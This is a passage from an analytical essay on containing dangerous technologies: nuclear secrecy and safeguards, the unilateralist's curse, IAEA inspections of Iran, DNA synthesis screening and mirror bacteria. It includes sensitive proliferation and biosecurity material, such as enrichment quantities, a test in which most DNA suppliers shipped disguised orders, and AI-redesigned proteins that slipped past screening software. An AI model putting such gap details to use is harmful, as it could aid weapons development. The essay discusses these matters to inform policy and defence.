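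The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and within days Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them until printing was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr joined despite his doubts. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined.

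Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he feared that a team that held back its results would lose the credit and the funding for nuclear power research to a team that published. He had heard of the plan only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and he doubted that everyone would comply. A misleading American press release had also convinced his team that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their result. (In the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth instead blames a letter that the *Physical Review* received before all the Americans had joined.) On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and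 official research followed.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water, a very rare alternative. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

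That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee of physicists controlled all American publication on the subject, without any help from the government. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date, but physicists accepted the plan mainly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

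Szilard failed to hide the general fact that a chain reaction was possible, which several laboratories were about to discover anyway. He was more successful at hiding a difficult measurement that few people could make. Even that success depended on a German mistake, and the secret had to last only until the end of the war.

### Rediscovery and the unilateralist's curse

At least three teams, two at Columbia and one in Paris, showed in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons. Over the next year, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union separately concluded that a reactor would work with the right material to slow the neutrons. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed the danger in 1939. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he vowed to tell no one, and considers it plausible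 that others did the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project.

Rediscovery gives many people the power to release the same secret, which exposes them to the unilateralist's curse: whoever is most inclined to publish decides for everyone. If each of *n* well-meaning scientists has an independent probability *p* of wrongly concluding that publication would be good, then

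*probability that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, publication has a true value of −1, and each scientist's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each scientist then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the value is positive. With four scientists, the chance that someone publishes is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent, and it rises to about 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty. The chance is this high even though the scientists' average estimate is likely to be close to the truth.

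Talking it over could help, but sometimes sharing the information can itself cause harm, which makes it an information hazard. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest a way to adjust without communicating. A scientist inclined to publish should ask what publication would be worth *given that everyone else who could publish has decided against it*. In one version of their model, a lone scientist should publish whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two scientists, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.

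*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies earlier work on voting to show that rational people who share the same goal would not simply follow their own impressions. The unilateralist's curse therefore affects people who fail to take each other's reasoning into account. This correction to the theory is fair but of limited practical help, because scientists often don't know how many others have made the same discovery.

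The events of 1939 also differed from the model in two ways. First, Joliot had prestige and funding at stake, so his disagreement with Szilard was not purely about the common good. Second, the scientists' errors were not independent. Fermi, Bohr and the French team all thought a bomb was unlikely for years to come, because nobody had seriously considered separating a large amount of the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Agreement among experts is weak evidence that publication is safe when they have all overlooked the same possibility.

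### Secrets after the war

Soviet intelligence learned of the Western research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet designers set out simply to copy it. The stolen secrets helped, but most of the work remained. Even with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, the Soviets took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

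Other people learned about atomic bombs without spies. Soon after the war, young physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on reactors, plutonium and atomic bombs, drawing on the large literature physicists had published before the war. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, none of the physicists was an expert on these topics, which was the point of the exercise.

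In the 1960s the American government ran a more thorough test, the Nth Country Experiment, at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The goal was to learn whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed the experiment. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. They could use only public literature and unclassified technical help, including computing. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that no one could give them hints through facial expressions.

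The team finished after about three person-years of work. Experts told them that their weapon, if built, would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. A summary caused a stir when the government declassified it in 2003. In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) describes it as an official finding that nuclear weapon design had essentially no secrets left.

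That conclusion needs two qualifications. James Frank, the weapon designer who supervised the project, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Everyone has known this since August 1945, which makes the outlook for secrecy worse.

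In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland maintained that he had used only unclassified sources, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone thinks of it, whatever its source. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly restraining a magazine was a lesser evil than contributing to a nuclear war.

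The case itself drew attention to the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator pointing out published sources that already revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

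As far as Bostrom and colleagues can tell, only four governments knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb before a small magazine published it, and all four had chosen not to reveal it. But readers of the article still could not make a hydrogen bomb. The Livermore physicists had been confident in their fission design without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Testing takes a state's resources and is difficult to hide.

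Secrecy still has some value. When the Department of Energy released records of the Nth Country Experiment, its reviewers removed even the list of publicly available works that the physicists had read. Such a list would save a bomb-maker time, even if each item on it is in a library. The National Security Archive is appealing some of the cuts but accepts that design information deserves special protection.

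### Can people forget how to make a bomb?

Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons are partly an exception. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another. Riding a bicycle is an example of tacit knowledge, since few cyclists could explain how they do it.

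"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing and building nuclear weapons takes physics and also tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If the world disarmed and the last designers died without training successors, much of the skill would be lost even though the textbooks survived. Anyone who wanted a bomb would then have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

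The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on history and on interviews with weapon designers. In 1943 the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. After the war, Britain tried to copy the American bomb with scientists who had worked on the original, and still took longer than the Manhattan Project. Iraq bought advanced equipment before the 1991 Gulf War, then had to spend time learning how to use it. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even computer programs of up to a million lines of code could not replace human judgment. They counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the United States, and the number was falling.

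Some of this evidence is ambiguous. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, but it had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so that time does not show how long the design alone would have taken. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that tacit skill matters less, because physicists who had no contact with experienced designers apparently produced plans detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. But they never had to make anything, and much of the tacit skill lies in the making. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey far less than people imagined.

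Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Forgetting how to build nuclear weapons would therefore be more effective at preventing a reliable modern arsenal than at preventing a single primitive bomb, which is the weapon a terrorist would most likely want.

Bostrom is right that the idea of nuclear weapons will survive, along with the knowledge that they work. But the ability to build them can still weaken, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, which would give a disarmed world more warning if someone tried to rearm. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) goes further, describing disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. The more of that system a country dismantles, the longer it would take to rebuild. None of this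 would help with a weapon as simple as Bostrom's easy nukes, because making one wouldn't depend on skills that could be lost.

The skill of designing nuclear weapons has had no chance to fade so far. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernizing their arsenals in 2025, so their designers are still practising and training successors.

### Why fissile material is a choke point

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs, besides the will, to build a bomb. The first item is enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make in the form and quantity a weapon requires. The list also includes physicists, chemists, computing power, money, and organizations able to manage a huge construction project. Many countries have all of these.

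Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so no simple chemical process can separate the two. Enrichment plants rely on the tiny difference in mass and repeat the same small step many times. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, hardly exists in nature. A country has to produce it in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

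Both routes to fissile material take large, expensive facilities. For the imaginary country in the Nth Country Experiment, making the material was the main expense. The National Security Archive's documents give a typical estimate of $60 million to build the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them, in the dollars of the time, with a staff of several hundred. Two or three physicists could design the weapon, but a group that tried to produce the material would have to buy specialized machinery and hire hundreds of people, any of whom might reveal the project.

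The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 builds on this scarcity. Its members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to pursue disarmament. (An American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, would have gone much further and put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority.)

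The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much unirradiated bomb-usable material within about a month.

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes three parts of the system: states report how much material they have, inspectors review the design of each facility, and they visit it to check the reports. The accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking:

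*material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

The difference between the plutonium in a plant's records and the amount measured should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures the flow to within half a per cent would have an uncertainty of 40 kilograms, or five "significant quantities". Accounting alone could not reveal whether someone was slowly stealing enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-evident seals to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been.

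Monitoring nuclear material takes far less effort than watching people. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that in one recent year inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, visited over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days each, and reached conclusions about 179 states.

### What inspectors missed, and what South Africa gave up

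Counting declared material doesn't reveal undeclared factories. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and in the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected its declared facilities while Saddam Hussein's government ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at the same complex. Inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Material was still the obstacle, since Iraq had not produced enough for even one bomb. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples.

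The network run by A. Q. Khan exploited a different gap by trading mainly in the means of producing fissile material rather than the material itself. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company in the 1970s and took designs for its centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, back to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using ordinary workshops and trading companies in several countries. It collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had spent years buying equipment without getting an enrichment plant to work, which fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi found about Iraq. But the network had operated for well over a decade, and its other customers got much further. Restricting access to fissile material therefore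 also requires controlling the trade in machines that can produce it.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. The IAEA checked years of production records against the remaining uranium and found no sign that anything was missing. Mackenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence had followed the programme in reasonable detail before it was disclosed, even though it was small and covert.

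The inspectors could check South Africa's claim only because fissile material can be counted. They had no comparable way to check whether the country's engineers still knew how to build weapons. South Africa also kept the uranium, under safeguards, so it gave up its weapons but not every means of making more.

### The state of safeguards in late 2026

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are only nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The number has stayed low partly because fissile material is scarce, and partly because many countries that could make it rely on an ally's weapons or don't want their own.

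The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual assessment by the Swedish research institute SIPRI. The total is far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document. SIPRI's director sees this as damaging to the bargain between the countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

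Iran is the most serious test of the inspection system. In June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, far above the 3.67 per cent limit in a 2015 agreement that no longer applies. Bomb-makers generally use about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60 per cent. About 140 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of uranium-235. Enrichment to 60 per cent reduces the uranium holding that kilogram to 1.7 kilograms, and enrichment to 90 per cent reduces it to 1.1. Iran's stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, similarly warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, 2025).

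Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. It let them into some undamaged sites for a time, but after a second war began in February 2026, they had access only to the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

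By November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without seeing material that they would normally check about once a month. Grossi told member states that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. In March he believed that much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency does not know where the new plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The gap in inspections is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that once inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, they can no longer be sure that their inventory is accurate, even if they eventually return.

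The bombing damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium more than inspections ever had, but it also ended the inspectors' counts of Iran's nuclear material. Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that attacks have twice followed IAEA findings. Other governments may conclude that an inspected facility is an easier target. If they do, the inspection system will lose the cooperation that keeps it inexpensive. In a June statement to his board, Grossi said that the conflict had had a "detrimental effect" on safeguards (IAEA, 2026).

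### What could erode the choke point

Control over nuclear materials could weaken for political reasons, if more countries enriched uranium or fewer let inspectors in. A technical change, such as an easy way to make usable plutonium, could weaken it more permanently. Nielsen notes that nobody knows such a method, and considers this fortunate because some weapons experts have thought that the remaining steps to a crude bomb are disturbingly simple. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden, of the Nth Country Experiment, similarly thought that a terrorist group with enough skill and resources could certainly build a nuclear weapon.

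The best-known candidate is laser isotope separation, the technology that Bostrom would restrict. It uses light tuned so precisely that it affects uranium-235 and leaves uranium-238 almost untouched, so the two can be separated. In principle this takes fewer repeated steps than a centrifuge plant needs, so a laser plant could be smaller and use less electricity, making it harder for intelligence agencies to detect.

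Lasers have not so far provided an easy way to enrich uranium. Several governments worked on laser enrichment for decades, but it did not replace centrifuges. American regulators licensed a commercial laser plant in 2012, but the company never built it. The technique also requires considerable tacit skill. Still, in 2000 scientists at a South Korean government laboratory secretly used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The IAEA learned of it only when South Korea disclosed the experiment in 2004. The amount was less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity, far too little for a bomb, but the case shows that such work by a small team can go unnoticed by inspectors for years. A cheaper version that produced kilograms would be dangerous, and companies would have good reason to develop one to lower the cost of reactor fuel.

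Nuclear weapons have been containable, as far as they have been, because of a particular combination of features:

- A bomb needs a material that nobody can find ready-made, and every proven way of producing it in quantity takes a large industrial effort.
- Inspectors can measure the material, so a country can prove much of what it claims, as South Africa did.
- Civilian users rarely need it in weapon-grade form. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, so a government can ban the dangerous product without banning the industry.
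- Written instructions are not enough. Countries that had designs and equipment still needed years to learn how to use them, which gave others time to find out.
- The projects that succeeded belonged to states, which have territory to inspect and something to lose from sanctions or retaliation.
- The system can survive some failures. North Korea left the treaty and has now assembled perhaps 60 warheads, which is dangerous but has not devastated civilization. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme and had time to improve their methods.

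## Biology: screening DNA orders and leaving a possible organism unmade

Most of the features that have made nuclear weapons containable are missing in biology. A bomb-maker needs kilograms of a material that only large industrial plants can produce, whereas someone growing microbes needs only a tiny sample to start with, because microbes multiply. A culture that doubles every hour is about 17 million times larger after a day. The stocktaking that nuclear inspectors rely on would be useless here, because it assumes that a stock doesn't grow by itself. A thief could take a trace of a culture without the loss showing in the laboratory's records.

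The equipment is also hard to monitor, because hospitals, universities, vaccine factories and breweries all own machines for growing and separating microbes. Power stations can run without weapon-grade uranium, but vaccine developers often have to work with the dangerous organism itself. Banning the organism would therefore also ban some of the work that protects people from it. A contagious germ also keeps copying itself after its release, so the amount made doesn't limit the damage.

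The main protection against biological weapons so far has been the difficulty of making them. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that found the main obstacle to be research skill rather than access to materials. The need for tacit knowledge thus provides much of the protection against biological weapons that scarce uranium provides against nuclear ones, but better tools can reduce that need.

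Clancy also draws on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half of them generalists with good forecasting records and half subject experts, debated such risks. The median generalist gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10 per cent. Both figures are slightly higher than the same groups' estimates for natural germs. A death toll of 1 per cent is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent.

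### How a supplier screens an order

Biology does have one partial choke point. Laboratories that want a particular stretch of DNA often order it from a company, which receives the sequence as text, builds the molecule and ships it. The genetic sequences of many dangerous germs are public, so the text is hard to protect. The company that turns text into a molecule can still refuse. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares screening to a security check, and a full check goes roughly as follows:

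1. The company checks the customer. It confirms who the buyer is and looks for signs that the buyer has no legitimate use for the order.
2. Software checks the sequence against databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match is only a warning, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.
3. Someone decides whether to fill the order, delay it while asking questions, or refuse it. A vaccine laboratory with a good explanation may get its DNA. If the company's doubts remain, it can report the order to the authorities.

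Each check makes up for a weakness in the other. A sequence check alone would block legitimate researchers or let everyone through, and a customer check alone would miss a respectable scientist with bad intentions. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) on an earlier American framework, companies could limit false alarms by exempting sequences that matched a dangerous organism but posed no known risk. They didn't have to verify the legitimacy of customers ordering those sequences.

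### Who has to screen in late 2026

Companies began screening DNA orders before governments asked them to. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American government issued voluntary guidance a year later. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), an executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding, but another order in 2025 overrode it, leaving the future of screening uncertain. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

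On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

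NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the previous framework, suppliers vouched for themselves, and Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized this in *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) for leaving dangerous gaps. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

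In late 2026, American law still doesn't require DNA companies to screen orders. The screening policy is a condition of federal grants, doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and can be revised by a later administration. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it.

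Congress could close this gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from January 2026 that would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. A House bill has similar aims. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, because companies that screen now compete with ones that avoid the expense. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

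*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand that parallel American efforts, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep American customers. This could spread screening without a treaty, but it would have little effect on suppliers with no American customers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent.

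### What screening misses

In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported a test of how well DNA suppliers screen orders. With the FBI's approval, they placed disguised orders for pieces of a historical pandemic virus, none of which could cause disease by itself. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them. The result suggests that voluntary screening was weak against people who deliberately evade it, who are the people it most needs to stop. It doesn't show that suppliers would miss an undisguised order.

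Screening software can also fail because it looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, redesigned known proteins of concern on a computer and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. The programs' developers then released patches, and the improved software caught about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked.

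The researchers told the developers about the flaw before they told the public, which is encouraging. But the repair works only at suppliers that install it. In *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, published in The Scientist, a DNA company's executive argues that governments have to make participation in screening mandatory and improve the technology at the same time.

Kevin Esvelt also worries that each supplier sees only its own orders, and that the new policy doesn't check sequences below its length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University describes a more basic limit of screening in 王's report, which is that biologists have many ways to alter an organism without ordering its DNA from scratch. Screening orders also doesn't stop someone from using an organism they already have.

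### Benchtop machines and Bostrom's monitored providers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so there is no outside company that could refuse the order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The November 2026 policy also covers their use. New machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for working offline.

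Gronvall points out that the rule applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in use, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it. An owner would also have plenty of time and privacy to try to defeat the lock on a machine in their own laboratory, whereas a customer who orders DNA from a company never touches the equipment.

Bostrom proposed stricter controls in 2019. Governments could have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesizer. He also suggested background checks for staff in some laboratories and perhaps licences for amateur biologists. With few providers, inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and each provider would see a larger share of any one customer's orders. However, ordinary researchers might pay more and wait longer, and an insider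 at one of the providers would have unusual power.

Policy is moving towards monitoring but not towards a small number of providers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 that suggest what advocates consider achievable. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers of synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the industry only just met these targets, and the 90 per cent refers to companies that screen, a malicious buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

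That is far below the 99.99 per cent or more that the worst Type-1 cases require. A buyer who knew which companies didn't screen could also do much better than choose at random, which is why Monrad and colleagues want policies to keep that information uncertain. But a company that refuses an order can call the police, and a buyer who gets the DNA still has to turn it into something that works. Screening seems well worth its modest cost as one obstacle among several, but it couldn't contain a technology that needed only one success from anyone in the world.

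### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror organism. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, accompanied a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included Endy, Esvelt and two Nobel laureates. The first author, Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up.

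Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a few look promising as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that doing so would take at least a decade, large investments and several technical advances.

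The case against making a mirror bacterium is that the defences of people, animals and plants might mostly fail against it, because immune systems recognize and attack microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape, so they might not control it either. It would not necessarily starve, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. If all of this held, the bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and kill many of the species in them, and nobody could recall it.

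Each of these steps is uncertain, and the catastrophe would require all of them. Nobody can test the whole chain without making the organism, so the authors put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. They recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund work to create them, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger isn't extraordinary. They would let research on mirror-image drugs continue.

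In Bostrom's scheme, this would begin as a Type-0 vulnerability, with well-meaning scientists releasing something they believed was safe. The warning has made such a release much less likely. If the method later became cheap, the danger would become Type-1, and a promise among scientists would no longer be enough.

The response has been unusually favorable. In February 2025, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California, fifty years after a famous conference there on genetic engineering, broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror life without convincing evidence that it is safe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock forward in January 2026 and complained that the international community had no plan for it. None of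 these recommendations and promises is binding on a laboratory that disagrees.

The sharpest dispute is over how early research towards a mirror cell should stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting mirror-image molecular biology. He regards a living mirror cell as a distant prospect, and the molecules are useful without one. For example, a mirror-image version of the machinery with which cells build proteins could make new drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Leaving the complete organism unmade would sacrifice little, since most of the known benefits come from the molecules. A ban that began several steps earlier would be safer but would sacrifice more, and the 2024 article alone is not enough to decide where research should stop.

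### How often restraint has held

Past cases can help show whether such a promise can last. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that seemed attractive. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he lists Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, which was never built, and radiological "death dust" weapons, which three governments gave up. States also abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. In a later comment, Maas said he had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis.

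Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the dangerous weapons that were built and hear little about those that weren't. When a government declines a technology, historians also tend to conclude that it would never have worked.

That conclusion is sometimes correct, though. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Weak batteries explain the decline of early electric cars at least as well as the reasons Maas gives, which are a taste for touring and the belief that petrol engines were more masculine. He acknowledges that motives are hard to separate. A case in which a technology was too expensive or didn't work is not evidence about whether people can resist one that works.

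The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for actors who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but declined because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated, and *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses what held each back. The table combines these two sources and adds the main reason for doubting each case.

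| Technology | Estimated benefit forgone | What held it back | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments | Warming isn't yet costly enough for anyone to be strongly tempted |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, costly safety rules and public fear | Much of the benefit is cleaner air, which no company can sell |
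| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards | A company might have earned little more by finishing sooner |

Korzekwa considers the last column the biggest weakness of the exercise. A technology can be worth trillions to society but very little to the people who would have to develop it, in which case leaving it undeveloped takes little restraint.

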